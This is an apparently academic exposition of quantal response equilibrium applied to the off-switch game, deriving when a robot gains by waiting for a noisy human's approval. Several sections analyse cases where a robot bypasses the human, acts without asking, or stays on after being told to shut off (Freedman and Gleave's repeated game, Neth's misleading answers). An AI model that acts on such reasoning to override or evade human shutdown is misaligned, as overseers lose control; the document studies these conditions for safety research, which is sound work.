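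According to Haile and colleagues, the 1995 paper suggested two interpretations of the disturbances. On the error reading, a disturbance is "the error made by player i in calculating his expected utility", perhaps because the calculation takes effort. On the payoff reading, it represents "unmodeled determinants" of the player's utility. Haile and colleagues add that one need not take the disturbances literally and can treat them as a device for smoothing the sharp jumps in best responses.

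Some applications leave little doubt about which reading fits. Noisy choice models began with experiments in which people judged which of two lights was brighter, where a wrong answer is an error of perception. In Liu and Maccheroni's main example, a population decides whether to get vaccinated, and the disturbances are people's underlying health conditions, which affect the real benefits and harms of the choice to each person. Most cases are less clear. In their 2018 primer, Goeree and colleagues treat the noise as either bounded rationality or unobserved variables, and remark that economists more often take the second view.

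### Matching pennies in the laboratory

If disturbances were negligible, raising a player's own payoff should leave that player's mix almost unchanged in a game like Row and Column's. Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, tested this with students from economics classes at the University of Virginia. Each version had 25 people in each role, paired at random, who played once for money. Row chose Top or Bottom, and Column chose Left or Right. In one version, Row earned 80 cents at (Top, Left) or (Bottom, Right) and 40 cents otherwise, and Column earned 80 cents when Row earned 40 and vice versa. The other two versions differed only in Row's payoff at (Top, Left).

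| Row's payoff at (Top, Left) | Top: Nash | Top: observed | Left: Nash | Left: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 cents | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 cents | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 44 cents | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

Row players almost always followed their own payoffs. Column players seem to have expected this, and their choices were close to the Nash mix. Goeree and Holt concluded that the mixed equilibrium works in the symmetric game only by coincidence.

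With 96% of Row players choosing Top, Left paid a Column player 41.6 cents on average and Right paid 78.4, yet four of the 25 Column players chose Left. If they knew the odds, each must have had a disturbance of more than 36.8 cents in favour of Left, which is large when the two amounts a Column player could earn differ by only 40 cents. But the game was played only once, so players had no chance to learn the odds, and some of these four may have guessed wrongly about Row. Friedman and Ward (2019) separated noise in beliefs from noise in actions by asking players for their beliefs as well as recording their actions, in a family of asymmetric games with varied payoffs. They found that both kinds of noise mattered.

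The simplest QRE gets the direction of Goeree and Holt's results right but not the size. If both players care only about money and share the same λ, no value of λ in the logit form puts Top above about 85% in the 320-cent game or below about 35% in the 44-cent game. In the 320-cent game, 24 of 25 Row players chose Top, about three more than the 85% limit allows, which could be chance. In the 44-cent game, only 2 of 25 did, which is much harder to reconcile with the 35% limit. To explain their one-shot games, Goeree and Holt drop the assumption of correct beliefs and have players reason about each other with more noise at each further step.

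Own-payoff effects are weaker when people play repeatedly. *Revisiting the Asymmetric Matching Pennies Contradiction in China* reports that Row players in earlier repeated experiments chose the high-payoff action about 59% to 64% of the time, whereas Nash equilibrium predicts 50%. The simple QRE tends to overstate the effect in such experiments. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, found that a QRE with risk-averse players fits the data from such games very well, with similar estimates of risk aversion across games.

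*Revisiting the Asymmetric Matching Pennies Contradiction in China* (2023) found a different result using Goeree and Holt's two asymmetric games, with 50 rounds of each played at Tsinghua University in 2012. In the 320-cent version, Row's choices were on average three percentage points from an even split, a difference that was not statistically significant. The paper suggests that people from collectivist cultures may be better at taking another player's perspective.

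Column's behaviour is evidence against reading these results as support for Nash equilibrium, and so for negligible disturbances. In the first session, Column players chose Right 71% of the time instead of the predicted 87.5%. Against that mix, Top was worth about 53 cents more to Row than Bottom, in the units of the original game. A Row player who cared only about money and made few errors would nearly always have chosen Top, so an even split requires either a lot of noise or some other motive. The study's QRE analysis attributes the split to spite, meaning that Row players accepted less money to hold down Column's earnings. The same kind of analysis attributes altruism to the American players. Choices that look noisy when a researcher counts only money may therefore partly reflect preferences over the other player's payoff.

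### The dispute over what QRE rules out

Haile and colleagues proved that no data can contradict QRE if the disturbances are restricted little enough. For any finite game and any frequencies that give every action a positive probability, there are disturbances with mean zero that make those frequencies a QRE. This remains true if the disturbances must be independent across a player's actions, or if they may be dependent but must have the same distribution for every action.

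The result also applies to a single person's decision. Suppose an act is worth 1 to the human in the off-switch game, and an analyst wants a model in which she vetoes it 90% of the time. Using a construction that Goeree and colleagues describe, the analyst can give switching off a disturbance of +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1, which averages zero, and give the act no disturbance. Nine times in ten, switching off then seems worth 2 and the act only 1, so she vetoes it.

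A small change to the example gives both options' disturbances the same distribution. The act's disturbance is drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, and the other disturbance is 2 higher, with 20 subtracted if the result is above 10. The other disturbance minus the act's is again +2 nine times in ten and −18 otherwise.

A robot therefore can't learn anything about an act's worth, U, from the human's answers if it knows only how often she approves that kind of act and assumes only that the disturbances average zero.

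Goeree and colleagues replied with regular QRE, which places four conditions directly on the choice probabilities:

- Every action has a positive probability.
- The probabilities change smoothly with expected payoffs.
- An action's probability rises when its own expected payoff rises and the others stay the same.
- Of two actions, the player chooses the one with the higher expected payoff more often.

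The human who vetoes 90% of good acts violates the last condition, while a soft-max human satisfies all four.

These conditions are restrictive even without a formula for the noise. In Row and Column's game, they require P(T) to be between 1/2 and 1 and P(L) to be between 1/4 and 1/2, an eighth of all possible pairs. Every pair strictly inside that region is a logit QRE if the players can have different values of λ. For example, P(T) = 0.9 and P(L) = 0.3 requires a λ of about 11 for Row and 1.1 for Column. In Goeree and Holt's two asymmetric games, the corresponding regions cover about 19% and 20% of all pairs, and the observed frequencies fell inside both.

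In their 2018 primer, Goeree and colleagues call the criticism irrelevant in practice because virtually all applications assume that disturbances are independent and identically distributed across actions. That assumption about the noise restores sharp predictions, but a good fit in one game does little to support it. Haile and colleagues also observe that researchers typically estimate a new λ for each version of a game. Holding the distribution fixed across versions has sometimes worked and sometimes failed.

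Haile and colleagues recommend tests that vary the payoffs while holding the distribution of disturbances fixed by assumption. For a human with two options, this assumption implies only that she does not approve less often as U rises. A human with hidden payoffs and a human who makes mistakes can both pass that test.

Velez and Brown (2019), in *The paradox of monotone structural QRE*, found the opposite problem, that a structural QRE restricted to choosing better actions more often can be too narrow once some player has three or more actions. In their example, a player's best action beats the middle one by twice as much as the middle one beats the worst. Probabilities of 0.62, 0.35 and 0.03 put the three actions in the right order. But under the logit form, the ratio of best to middle must be the square of the ratio of middle to worst, so the best action would have to be about 136 times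 as likely as the middle one. Velez and Brown proved that such gaps remain whatever the distribution of the disturbances.

There is no such gap with two actions per player, so this problem does not affect a human who can only approve or veto. It could arise if she had a third option, such as sending the proposal back for changes. Work on the dispute continues in *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (Gui and Taşkesen, 2025), which models players who know how each action's disturbance is distributed but not how the disturbances depend on one another, and who resolve that uncertainty optimistically. The model is testable if the separate distributions are fixed in advance; otherwise it is as unfalsifiable as unrestricted QRE.

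### The half of QRE in the off-switch game

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' analysis of the off-switch game, only the human responds noisily to payoffs, as a QRE player would. The robot knows β, correctly anticipates her errors, and always takes its best option. In QRE terms, her λ is 1/β and the robot's is infinite.

In a full QRE, the robot would choose noisily too. In the car sale with β = 5 for the human, waiting is worth about 4.8, selling at once 2, and shutting down 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot always waits. A robot that followed the logit rule with the same β would wait 51% of the time, sell without asking 29% of the time, and shut itself down 20% of the time. The full QRE may be the more relevant model for a designer who doubts that the robot will carry out its calculation reliably.

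The robot's noise would not change the human's behaviour, however. She knows U and moves last, so she compares U with 0 whatever led the robot to ask her. One can therefore find her choice probabilities first and then the robot's, without solving simultaneous equations. If she did not know U, the robot's decision to ask would be evidence about the act, and the strength of that evidence would depend on the robot's noise. Her choice probabilities and the robot's would then depend on each other, as in a full QRE.

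Such feedback can have large effects. In another of Goeree and Holt's experiments, two players each named an amount between 180 and 300 cents. Both received the lower amount, and the player who named the higher one paid the other a penalty. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to name 180, whatever the size of the penalty. With a penalty of 180 cents, close to 80% of players did so. With a penalty of 5 cents, about the same share named the highest amounts, and the average was 280. QRE can explain this because naming a high amount costs little when the penalty is small, and players who expect others to name high amounts have reason to raise their own. Noise cannot build up this way in the off-switch game as long as the human knows U.

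One of these experiments also closely parallels the half of QRE that remains, in which a first mover allows for a second mover's errors. The first player could take a safe payoff or let a second player choose between the best outcome for both and one that was worse for both. When the bad choice was expensive for the second player, most first players handed over the decision, and no second player chose badly. When the bad choice cost the second player only 2 cents, a majority of first players took the safe payoff. When Goeree and Holt multiplied the other payoffs by five but kept that cost at 2 cents, 80% of first players took the safe payoff. A soft-max second player with β = 10 cents would make the bad choice 45% of the time if it cost 2 cents and less than 1% of the time if it cost 50 cents.

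Goeree and Holt note that spite or rivalry could also lead someone to make a bad choice that costs only 2 cents. The first player doesn't need to know whether the cause would be spite or carelessness, because the loss is the same. Likewise, Row cares how often Column plays L, but not why. In ordinary games, a player's disturbance affects the other players only through the action it leads to, so researchers can estimate a QRE without settling how to interpret it.

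The off-switch robot is in a different position because its payoff is the human's own welfare. When she approves an act, the robot gains U if ε is an error and U + ε if ε is part of her payoff, so her choice rule π alone does not determine the value of waiting.

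## Compute the incentive to defer when the noise is part of the human's payoff

If the disturbance ε is part of the human's payoff, the robot never does worse by waiting for her decision, however erratic her choices look. Larger disturbances can only strengthen its incentive to defer, because they mean she has stronger private reasons, which the robot would ignore by acting alone.

Suppose the robot in the car sale example is certain that U = 10. On half the days, the human's sister wants to borrow the car, which makes the sale worth 15 less to the human. On the other half, the human is short of cash, which makes it worth 15 more. The human knows which kind of day it is, but the robot doesn't. If the robot sells at once, the human gets 25 or −5, which averages 10. If the robot asks first, the human approves the sale when it is worth 25 and vetoes it when it is worth −5, getting 0 instead.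 The average is then 12.5, so Δ = 2.5.

### Why waiting cannot lose

Let V = U + ε be the human's welfare from the act, where ε has mean zero and is independent of U. She knows V when she answers and approves when V > 0, so waiting is worth E[max(V, 0)]. Acting at once is worth E[V] = E[U] + E[ε] = μ, and shutting down is worth 0. The proof of Theorem 1 now carries over with V in place of U. It shows that E[max(V, 0)] is at least max(E[V], 0), so

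Δ = E[max(V, 0)] − max(μ, 0) ≥ 0.

That proof works for any distribution of V. It doesn't require ε to have a mean of zero or be independent of U, so the robot doesn't need an accurate model of her private reasons to know that waiting is safe. When μ is positive, Δ also equals E[max(−V, 0)], the average loss that her vetoes prevent.

To see why Δ cannot fall as the disturbance gets larger, write ε = kη, where η has a fixed distribution with mean zero and k sets the scale. For any given U and η, max(U + kη, 0) is a convex function of k, so its average is convex in k too. That average is lowest at k = 0, because max(x, 0) is convex in x and adding mean-zero noise to x cannot lower its average. A convex function with its minimum at zero never falls as k rises from zero. Since max(μ, 0) doesn't depend on k, Δ never falls either.

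Δ may not rise at first as the private reasons get larger. If the private reasons in the car sale were worth 5 in either direction instead of 15, the sale would always be worth at least 5, so she would never veto it and Δ would be zero. At 20 in either direction, Δ would be 5.

### Two closed forms

Suppose the robot knows that U = u and that ε is logistic with scale β, so that her choices follow the soft-max rule. Raising u slightly raises her payoff by the same amount if she approves and by nothing if she vetoes. The slope of the value of waiting is therefore her probability of approving, and the value itself is the area under her choice rule to the left of u:

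E[max(u + ε, 0)] = ∫₋∞ᵘ dx/(1 + exp(−x/β)) = β ln(1 + exp(u/β)).

Subtracting max(u, 0) gives

Δ = β ln(1 + exp(−|u|/β)).

With u = 10 and β = 5, waiting is worth 10.63, so Δ is 0.63. She vetoes the sale about 12% of the time, and each veto saves her 5.3 on average. With β = 10, she vetoes 27% of the time, each veto saves her 11.6 on average, and Δ rises to 3.13. For a given β, Δ is greatest at u = 0, where it is β ln 2, or about 0.69β. If the robot instead holds its original belief about the car, with a 0.6 chance of +10 and a 0.4 chance of −10, then β = 5 gives Δ = 4.63, compared with 4 for a rational human with no disturbance.

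When U and ε are both Gaussian, so is V, with mean μ and variance s² = σ² + τ². Writing V = μ + sz, where z is standard normal, and integrating over the values of z that make V positive gives

E[max(V, 0)] = μΦ(μ/s) + sφ(μ/s), and so Δ = sφ(μ/s) − |μ|Φ(−|μ|/s).

This is the formula for a rational human with s in place of σ. Its derivative with respect to s is φ(μ/s), which is positive, so increasing either source of uncertainty strengthens the incentive. The table gives Δ for μ = 1.

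| | τ = 0 | τ = 1 | τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.396 |
| σ = 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.113 | 0.417 |
| σ = 1 | 0.083 | 0.200 | 0.480 |

The independence of U and ε matters because, if their correlation is ρ, then s² = σ² + τ² + 2ρστ, and a sufficiently negative ρ makes V less uncertain than U. Private reasons that tend to offset U would then weaken the incentive to defer, but could not make it negative.

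### Certain of U but not of V

By Corollary 1, a robot certain of U has no reason to wait for a human who may err. This is consistent with the top row of the table, where σ is zero and Δ is positive whenever τ is, because the corollary applies to a robot certain of the human's payoff, which is now V. A robot that is sure the sale is worth 10 apart from her private circumstances does not know about the sister, so it is not certain of V. If it knew V exactly, it would be indifferent to waiting, since this human never errs about V.

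An AI that defers because it is uncertain may have no uncertainty left, and so no reason to defer, once it has learned everything it can about a person's preferences. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others raised this objection, the problem of "fully updated deference", and Gleave recalls it in a comment published with *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022). (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of games that includes the off-switch game.) On the payoff reading, if the human has a new ε for each decision, learning from her past choices drives σ towards zero but does not change τ. With μ = 1 and τ = 1, the incentive then levels off at 0.083.

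That floor may not last. If she has a stable taste that the robot has not noticed yet, it will show up in her choices, and the robot will come to count it as part of U. A robot that reads her messages may also find out about the sister before it asks.

### Payoffs from the outcome and payoffs from the button

The sister's request affects what the sale is worth whether or not the robot asks about it. Other private payoffs come from answering. The human might enjoy overruling a machine, or have her hands full when the question arrives. Let a be her private payoff from the act of approving and b her private payoff from pressing the off switch, both of which arise only if the robot waits. Waiting is then worth

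E[max(U + a, b)] = E[b] + E[max(U + a − b, 0)],

while acting at once is still worth μ and shutting down 0. If a and b both average zero, the earlier formulas hold with ε = a − b, so the attachment makes no difference to Δ.

The guarantee is weaker when the payoffs come from buttons than when they come from outcomes. Asking still leaves her at least as well off on average, provided that answering is not a nuisance on average, but it no longer does so on every occasion. If a and b both average −1, Δ falls by 1 and may become negative.

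Attaching the noise to buttons also has the odd consequence that a duplicate button raises the value of asking. Suppose the robot offers two identical buttons for approving the sale, each with its own Gumbel disturbance, as in the derivation of the soft-max rule. With u = 10 and β = 5, the value of asking rises from 10.63 to 13.79, leaving out a constant common to both. Fudenberg and Strzalecki (2015), in *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion*, explain that in such models every item added to a menu has a positive value because it offers "another chance for a good realization of the random shocks". If ε belongs to the outcome, both buttons lead to the same sale with the same ε, so the second adds no value.

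The logit formula does not imply this preference for more options. *Recursive Stochastic Choice* (2012), an earlier paper by the same two economists, describes two rules that both reduce to logit in a one-off choice. A person who follows one rule values flexibility, while a person who follows the other is averse to errors and values a menu less when it gains a bad option.

*Dynamic Random Utility* (Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki, 2019) separates shocks to consumption from shocks to actions. In its example, a person can consume one good now or wait and choose between two goods later. Many applied models give waiting its own shock, unrelated to anything the person will consume. In these models, people can choose to decide as early as possible more than half the time, even when delay is free and could bring better information. A human who chooses in advance whether the robot should consult her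 could likewise turn down free consultation. An analyst who adopts the payoff reading because of considerations like the sister should therefore attach ε to the outcome.

### Robots that avoid learning, and answers that mislead

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that the case for waiting depends on strong assumptions about the robot and its access to the human's preferences. Some of the objections concern I. J. Good's 1967 theorem on the value of free information. The theorem assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by conditionalization, the standard Bayesian rule.

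A designer may not want the first property. Many people give extra weight to the worst case, and a robot built to do the same may avoid free evidence because it could be misleading. A robot that uses ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones may also avoid free evidence. The second property may be unattainable. Exact conditionalization is computationally intractable in general, and a sophisticated agent would recognise that its updating might go wrong. Neth notes that any positive probability of such a failure creates some situation in which an expected-utility maximizer should refuse free information.

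These objections apply if the robot hears the human's answer and then decides what to do. They are much weaker if her answer takes effect automatically, as in the off-switch game. The robot then has nothing to update, and it gets max(V, 0), which is at least as good as either alternative in every possible state. Even a robot that considered only the worst case would have no reason to bypass her. Neth draws the same distinction in a note, adding that when the answer takes effect automatically, the threat to deference comes from misleading signals instead.

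Neth's example of such a signal has a robot, Rob, deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes that the booking's value to her is uniform between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40. If Alice always answers correctly, deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Now let her answer be misleading with probability m, whichever way her preference goes. Deferring is then worth

0.9(1 − m) × 45 − 0.1m × 5 = 40.5 − 41m,

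so Rob should book without asking once m exceeds about 1.2%. At m = 2%, deferring is worth 39.7. Hearing Alice's answer while keeping the final decision is worth exactly 40, because Rob would book whatever she said. Rob has no objection to learning in this case, only to being bound by what he hears.

With private payoffs, deferring remains worthwhile at a higher rate of such failures. When μ is positive and a fraction m of answers are reversed regardless of the stakes, Δ = E[max(−V, 0)] − mE|V|. Suppose Alice also has private reasons that shift the booking's value by 20, up or down with equal probability. The average loss that correct vetoes would prevent rises from 0.5 to 2.25, and E|V| rises from 41 to 44.5, so Rob should defer unless m exceeds about 5%.

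The payoff reading also means that some answers Rob might otherwise dismiss as misleading are accurate. If Alice turns down a hotel he was sure she would like, she may have a good reason that he cannot see. The reading does not cover a bad phone line, a lie or self-deception. In those cases her answer does not reflect V, and the proof that Δ cannot be negative no longer applies.

Neth accepts that a robot can reasonably ignore an answer that is probably misleading if the robot's prior is reasonable, but points out that designers turned to uncertain robots because they could not specify human preferences correctly. Specifying the right prior over those preferences is presumably just as hard. When answers are accurate and execution is automatic, a strange prior does not harm deference, since waiting is safe under any belief about V. But if answers can mislead, a robot with a strange prior may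 proceed with an irreversible plan, as in an example Neth borrows from Stuart Russell, where a robot carries out a climate plan that permanently turns the sky orange.

### A human who cannot see what the robot sees

The derivation also assumed that the human knows V. But the robot may know something about the act that she doesn't, even if she knows her own circumstances perfectly. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies this case with a rational human and a robot that shares her payoff.

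In the File Deletion Game, a robot has obtained code to delete some of the human's files. Only the human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the robot knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. The table gives the payoff from running the code. Not running it gives 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
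| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the robot always waits, the human cannot tell whether the code she is approving is legacy or modern. She vetoes on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and approves on version 2.0, where it is 2, so the expected payoff is 1. Under the best plan, the robot runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, while she answers as before. The expected payoff is then (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 7/4.

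Given how she answers, the robot's incentive depends on what it has seen. With modern code, waiting is worth 2.5 and running the code at once is worth 0, so Δ = 2.5. With legacy code, she would veto the code when it works and approve it when it fails, even though she makes no mistake given what she knows. Waiting is then worth −0.5 and running the code at once is worth 1, so Δ = −1.5.

If the robot can tell her which type of code it has, she approves only the two combinations with positive payoffs, so always waiting is worth 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the robot can communicate everything it observes, some best plan has it always wait. The same holds if the robot's observations are redundant, meaning that they add no information about the state of the world beyond what she observes herself. Redundancy doesn't require her to know everything, and the original off-switch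 game is a special case.

A partial improvement in the human's information can make the robot defer less, even as it raises the expected payoff. In a second version of the game, there are three equally likely operating systems, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and two types of code. Type A has payoffs of 1, −2 and 3 on the three systems, and type B has payoffs of −5, 3 and 3. If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, she approves on 2.0 alone, the robot always waits, and the expected payoff is 1. If she sees the full number, the best plan has her approve on 1.1 and 2.0, which is right for type B but wrong for type A on both 1.0 and 1.1. So the robot runs type A without asking, and the expected payoff rises to 4/3. Garber and colleagues found that slightly enlarging the set of messages the robot can send the human can have the same effect, if the robot still cannot tell her everything.

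### The price of a question

Waiting must also be free for the guarantee to hold. If each question costs the human c, the robot asks only when Δ exceeds c. For a known u and logistic private payoffs, that means

|u| < −β ln(exp(c/β) − 1),

provided c is less than β ln 2. With β = 5 and c = 1, the robot asks about acts worth between about −7.5 and 7.5 and decides the others alone. Once c reaches 3.5 it never asks. This is still more deference than Benavoli and colleagues found with their cost of communication, where a robot certain of U never waits. On the payoff reading it waits as long as her private reasons are likely enough to be worth the interruption.

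Freedman and Gleave give the example of a household robot that asks whether to shut off each time it is about to pick up a mug, rinse a plate or touch a cushion. Such a robot would do almost nothing its owner objected to, but it would be practically useless. They also point out that people judge short, simple steps more reliably than long plans, but that the number of questions grows in proportion to the number of steps.

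Repeating the game creates another difficulty, even when questions carry no penalty. Freedman and Gleave describe a game of 100 rounds in which one act is worth −1 and another is worth 1. If the robot proposes the bad act first and the human tells it to shut off, the robot does better by staying on, doing nothing that round and proposing the other act in the next. Letting the human answer "wait" as well as "shut off" removes the problem, because she can then reject one act without ending the game. If she still chooses to shut the robot off, it has no reason to resist.

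A designer could strengthen the robot's incentive to defer by making it assume larger private payoffs than people really have, because Δ grows with ε. This does no harm in the single-act game if asking doesn't reduce the human's payoff, but otherwise it wastes her time. Suppose u = 10, the true β is 2 and each question reduces her payoff by 0.5. Before that reduction, asking gains her 0.01 on average, but a robot that assumes β = 5 expects a gain of 0.63, so it asks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a related trade-off for a robot that overstates its uncertainty about U. Beyond a certain point, extra uncertainty strengthened the incentive to wait but lowered the value the robot produced, and the loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from.

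*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) combines a cost of asking with private information on both sides. In its example, a warehouse robot proposes a fast grab from a high shelf, and its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed. The operator cannot see this and puts the chance of such a hazard at 30%. The grab is worth 430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. The robot assigns a 50% probability to her having these preferences and 50% to her being someone who would never want to stop the grab. Asking costs 100.

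If the operator treats the question as routine, she calculates 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and lets the grab go ahead. The robot foresees this, so it avoids the cost of asking and brings down the stack. If both know that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she infers from the question that the grab is worth −840 and stops it. Asking is then worthwhile whenever the robot thinks there is more than a 100/840 chance, about 12%, that she is the kind of person who would object. This condition does not depend on her own estimate of how often shelves are damaged.

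The failure arises partly because Tong lets the robot only proceed or ask. A robot that could also shut itself down, as in the original game, would do better to abandon this grab than to proceed, unless the other kind of operator stood to gain more than 840.

Tong's remedy works only if the robot doesn't ask about sound shelves. If the robot waited before every grab, following Theorem 1, its asking would tell the operator nothing about the bracket, and it would have to report the damage in words. If it can't report the damage, she may still learn over repeated rounds. She may learn from the stacks that fall, or the robot may accept a loss by asking in a round when she will still say yes, so that she takes its next question seriously.

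## Compute the incentive when the noise is a mistake

If the disturbance is a mistake, waiting can leave the human worse off. Suppose the robot knows the sale is worth 10, but a badly worded notification makes it look 15 worse to the human on half the days and 15 better on the other half. She approves half the time, just as she did when she had private reasons. But each veto now loses 10, so waiting is worth 5 on average, while selling at once is worth 10. Δ is therefore −5, compared with +2.5 when she had private reasons.

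The calculation keeps the choice rule π and counts only U. Economists do something similar when people choose based on wrong expectations. *Welfare calculations in discrete choice models when anticipated and experienced attributes differ* (Train, 2015) describes how to value such choices by what people experience, for instance to assess damages for false advertising. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (2026) derives soft-max choice probabilities from Gumbel disturbances but leaves the disturbances out of the reward.

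### Theorem 2 from Stein's lemma

On the error reading, waiting is worth E[π(U)U]. When the robot's belief about U is Gaussian, a result called Stein's lemma simplifies this expression. The Gaussian density f satisfies (u − μ)f(u) = −σ²f′(u), so integrating by parts gives

E[(U − μ)π(U)] = σ²E[π′(U)], and so E[π(U)U] = μE[π(U)] + σ²E[π′(U)],

where π′ is the slope of the choice rule. The robot's best option without the human depends on the sign of μ:

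- If μ ≥ 0, the robot would act, which is worth μ. Subtracting μ gives Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − μ(1 − E[π(U)]), and 1 − E[π(U)] is the probability of a veto.
- If μ < 0, the robot would shut down, which is worth 0. Then Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|E[π(U)], and E[π(U)] is the probability of an approval.

In both cases the probability is that of the human overruling the robot's best guess, so

Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(she overrules the robot's best guess).

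This is Theorem 2 of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. Their formula is right, but their proof sketch swaps the cases for positive and negative μ. Anyone who followed the sketch literally would add |μ| times the probability that she goes along with the robot's best guess, instead of subtracting |μ| times the probability that she overrules it. They kept this error in the version they published in 2017.

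The first term is the covariance between U and the human's probability of approving, which measures how well her answers track U. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it just as often but at random. Writing Δ as the covariance minus the second term does not require Stein's lemma, so it holds for any belief the robot has. In the original car sale, with β = 5, the covariance is 3.66. She vetoes 42% of the time and μ is 2, so the second term is 0.85 and Δ is 2.81.

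For the soft-max rule, π′(U) = π(U)(1 − π(U))/β. The robot benefits when she becomes more likely to approve as U rises over the range of values it considers plausible. Randomness alone doesn't help it, even though the numerator is the variance of her yes-or-no answer. If μ = 10, σ = 1 and β = 0.1, she hardly ever errs, but she also approves almost every act the robot might propose, so her answer gives the robot almost no information and Δ is close to zero. If she tends to approve less often as U rises, so that the average slope is negative, Δ is negative too.

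### Which of them is the better judge

There is another way to see when Δ is positive. Suppose μ > 0, and imagine that the robot learns the size of the stakes, u, but not whether the act is worth +u or −u. Let r be its probability that the act is good. The human answers correctly with probability π(u) in either case, because the soft-max rule is symmetric. Acting is then worth u(2r − 1) and waiting is worth u(π(u) + r − 1), so waiting is better by

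u(π(u) − r).

The robot should wait if the human is more likely to be right than it is. In the car sale, she is right 88.1% of the time and the robot 60%, so Δ = 10 × 0.281 = 2.81, as before.

For a Gaussian belief, the robot's odds that the act is good are f(u)/f(−u) = exp(2μu/σ²). The human's odds of answering correctly are exp(u/β). Both are exponential in u, so whichever of them is the better judge at one level of stakes is the better judge at every level. On the error reading, with a Gaussian belief and the soft-max rule, the robot therefore has a positive incentive to wait exactly when

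σ² > 2β|μ|.

The robot's best guess is as reliable as the choice of a soft-max human with β = σ²/(2|μ|). If μ = 1 and the actual human's β is 1, the robot has an incentive to defer only when its standard deviation σ is above √2, or about 1.41. If μ doubles to 2, σ must be above 2.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state the condition for waiting in terms of the average slope of π and plot the boundary, but they do not give this closed form. Their plot has three panels, for means of −1/4, 0 and 1/4, with the robot's uncertainty σ on the horizontal axis and the human's noise β on the vertical axis. A black line marks Δ = 0. By the formula, it is the parabola β = 2σ² in both outer panels, and waiting is optimal below it. For example, the robot waits at σ = 0.5 if β is below 0.5, and at σ = 1 if β is below 2. The middle panel has no such line because, when the mean is 0, the robot gains by waiting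 at every finite β.

The two outer panels have the same boundary, but the robots behave differently above it. The robot with a mean of 1/4 acts without asking, as in the example of the toddler in the car. The robot with a mean of −1/4 also bypasses a human it considers a poor judge, but it switches itself off, so nothing happens. The case of a positive mean matters most to a designer worried about robots that act against people's wishes.

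### More noise, opposite effects

On the payoff reading, larger disturbances can only strengthen the incentive to wait. On the error reading, they weaken it. Writing λ for 1/β, the value of waiting under the soft-max rule changes with λ at the rate

d/dλ E[π(U)U] = E[U²π(U)(1 − π(U))],

which is positive unless U is always 0. Δ therefore falls steadily as β rises, from its value for a rational human down to −|μ|/2 for one who flips a coin.

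Manski and Sheshinski (2023), in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, proved the same result for any number of options. They compare a planner imposing one option on everybody with letting people choose for themselves, when people misjudge each option's utility by a random amount. The imposed option corresponds to the robot's best guess. They also generalize the point about lightning by proving that if people's choices are unrelated to their preferences, the best single option is at least as good for them on average as free choice. Between the extremes, which is better depends on how preferences and errors are distributed, and they warn that planners rarely know enough about either.

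Their analysis also separates how often people err from how much utility they lose by erring. The loss from a choice rule is the probability of each wrong choice times the utility it forgoes, averaged over the population. For a soft-max human facing stakes of u, the loss is u/(1 + exp(u/β)). It is small at low stakes, where each error forgoes little utility, and at high stakes, where errors are rare. It peaks at stakes of about 1.28β, where she errs 22% of the time and loses 0.278β on average. With β = 5, her average loss never exceeds 1.39 per question, whatever the robot believes about U.

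This gives a designer a rough test. If Δ is above 0.278β for a rational human, it is positive for a soft-max human. In the car sale the rational Δ is 4, so the test guarantees that the robot will wait for β up to about 14.4. The exact limit is about 24.7, so the test is conservative, but it requires no assumption about the shape of the robot's belief.

### The gap between the two readings

The human approves the same acts on either reading, so the gap between the two incentives is the average of ε over those acts, counting vetoes as zero. For logistic noise it has an exact form. Start from a known value u and write π for π(u). The soft-max rule gives

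ln π = u/β − ln(1 + exp(u/β)) and ln(1 − π) = −ln(1 + exp(u/β)).

The Shannon entropy of her choice, in nats, is H = −π ln π − (1 − π) ln(1 − π). Substituting the two logarithms and multiplying by β gives

βH = β ln(1 + exp(u/β)) − πu.

The first term on the right is the value of waiting on the payoff reading, and πu is its value on the error reading. Acting alone or shutting down is worth the same on both readings, because ε averages zero. If the robot is uncertain about U, one takes the average:

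Δ(payoff) − Δ(error) = βE[H(π(U))].

Entropy measures how unpredictable her answer is. It is 0 if she is certain to give one answer and ln 2, about 0.693, if both are equally likely. The gap is therefore always between 0 and 0.693β.

For U = β = 1, she approves 73.1% of the time on both readings. The entropy of her choice is 0.582, and the incentives are

Δ(payoff) = ln(1 + e⁻¹) = +0.313 and Δ(error) = −(1 − 0.731) = −0.269.

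She vetoes 26.9% of the time on both readings. On the payoff reading, the acts she vetoes would have been worth −1.16 to her on average, so her vetoes prevent losses. On the error reading, each veto loses her a payoff of 1.

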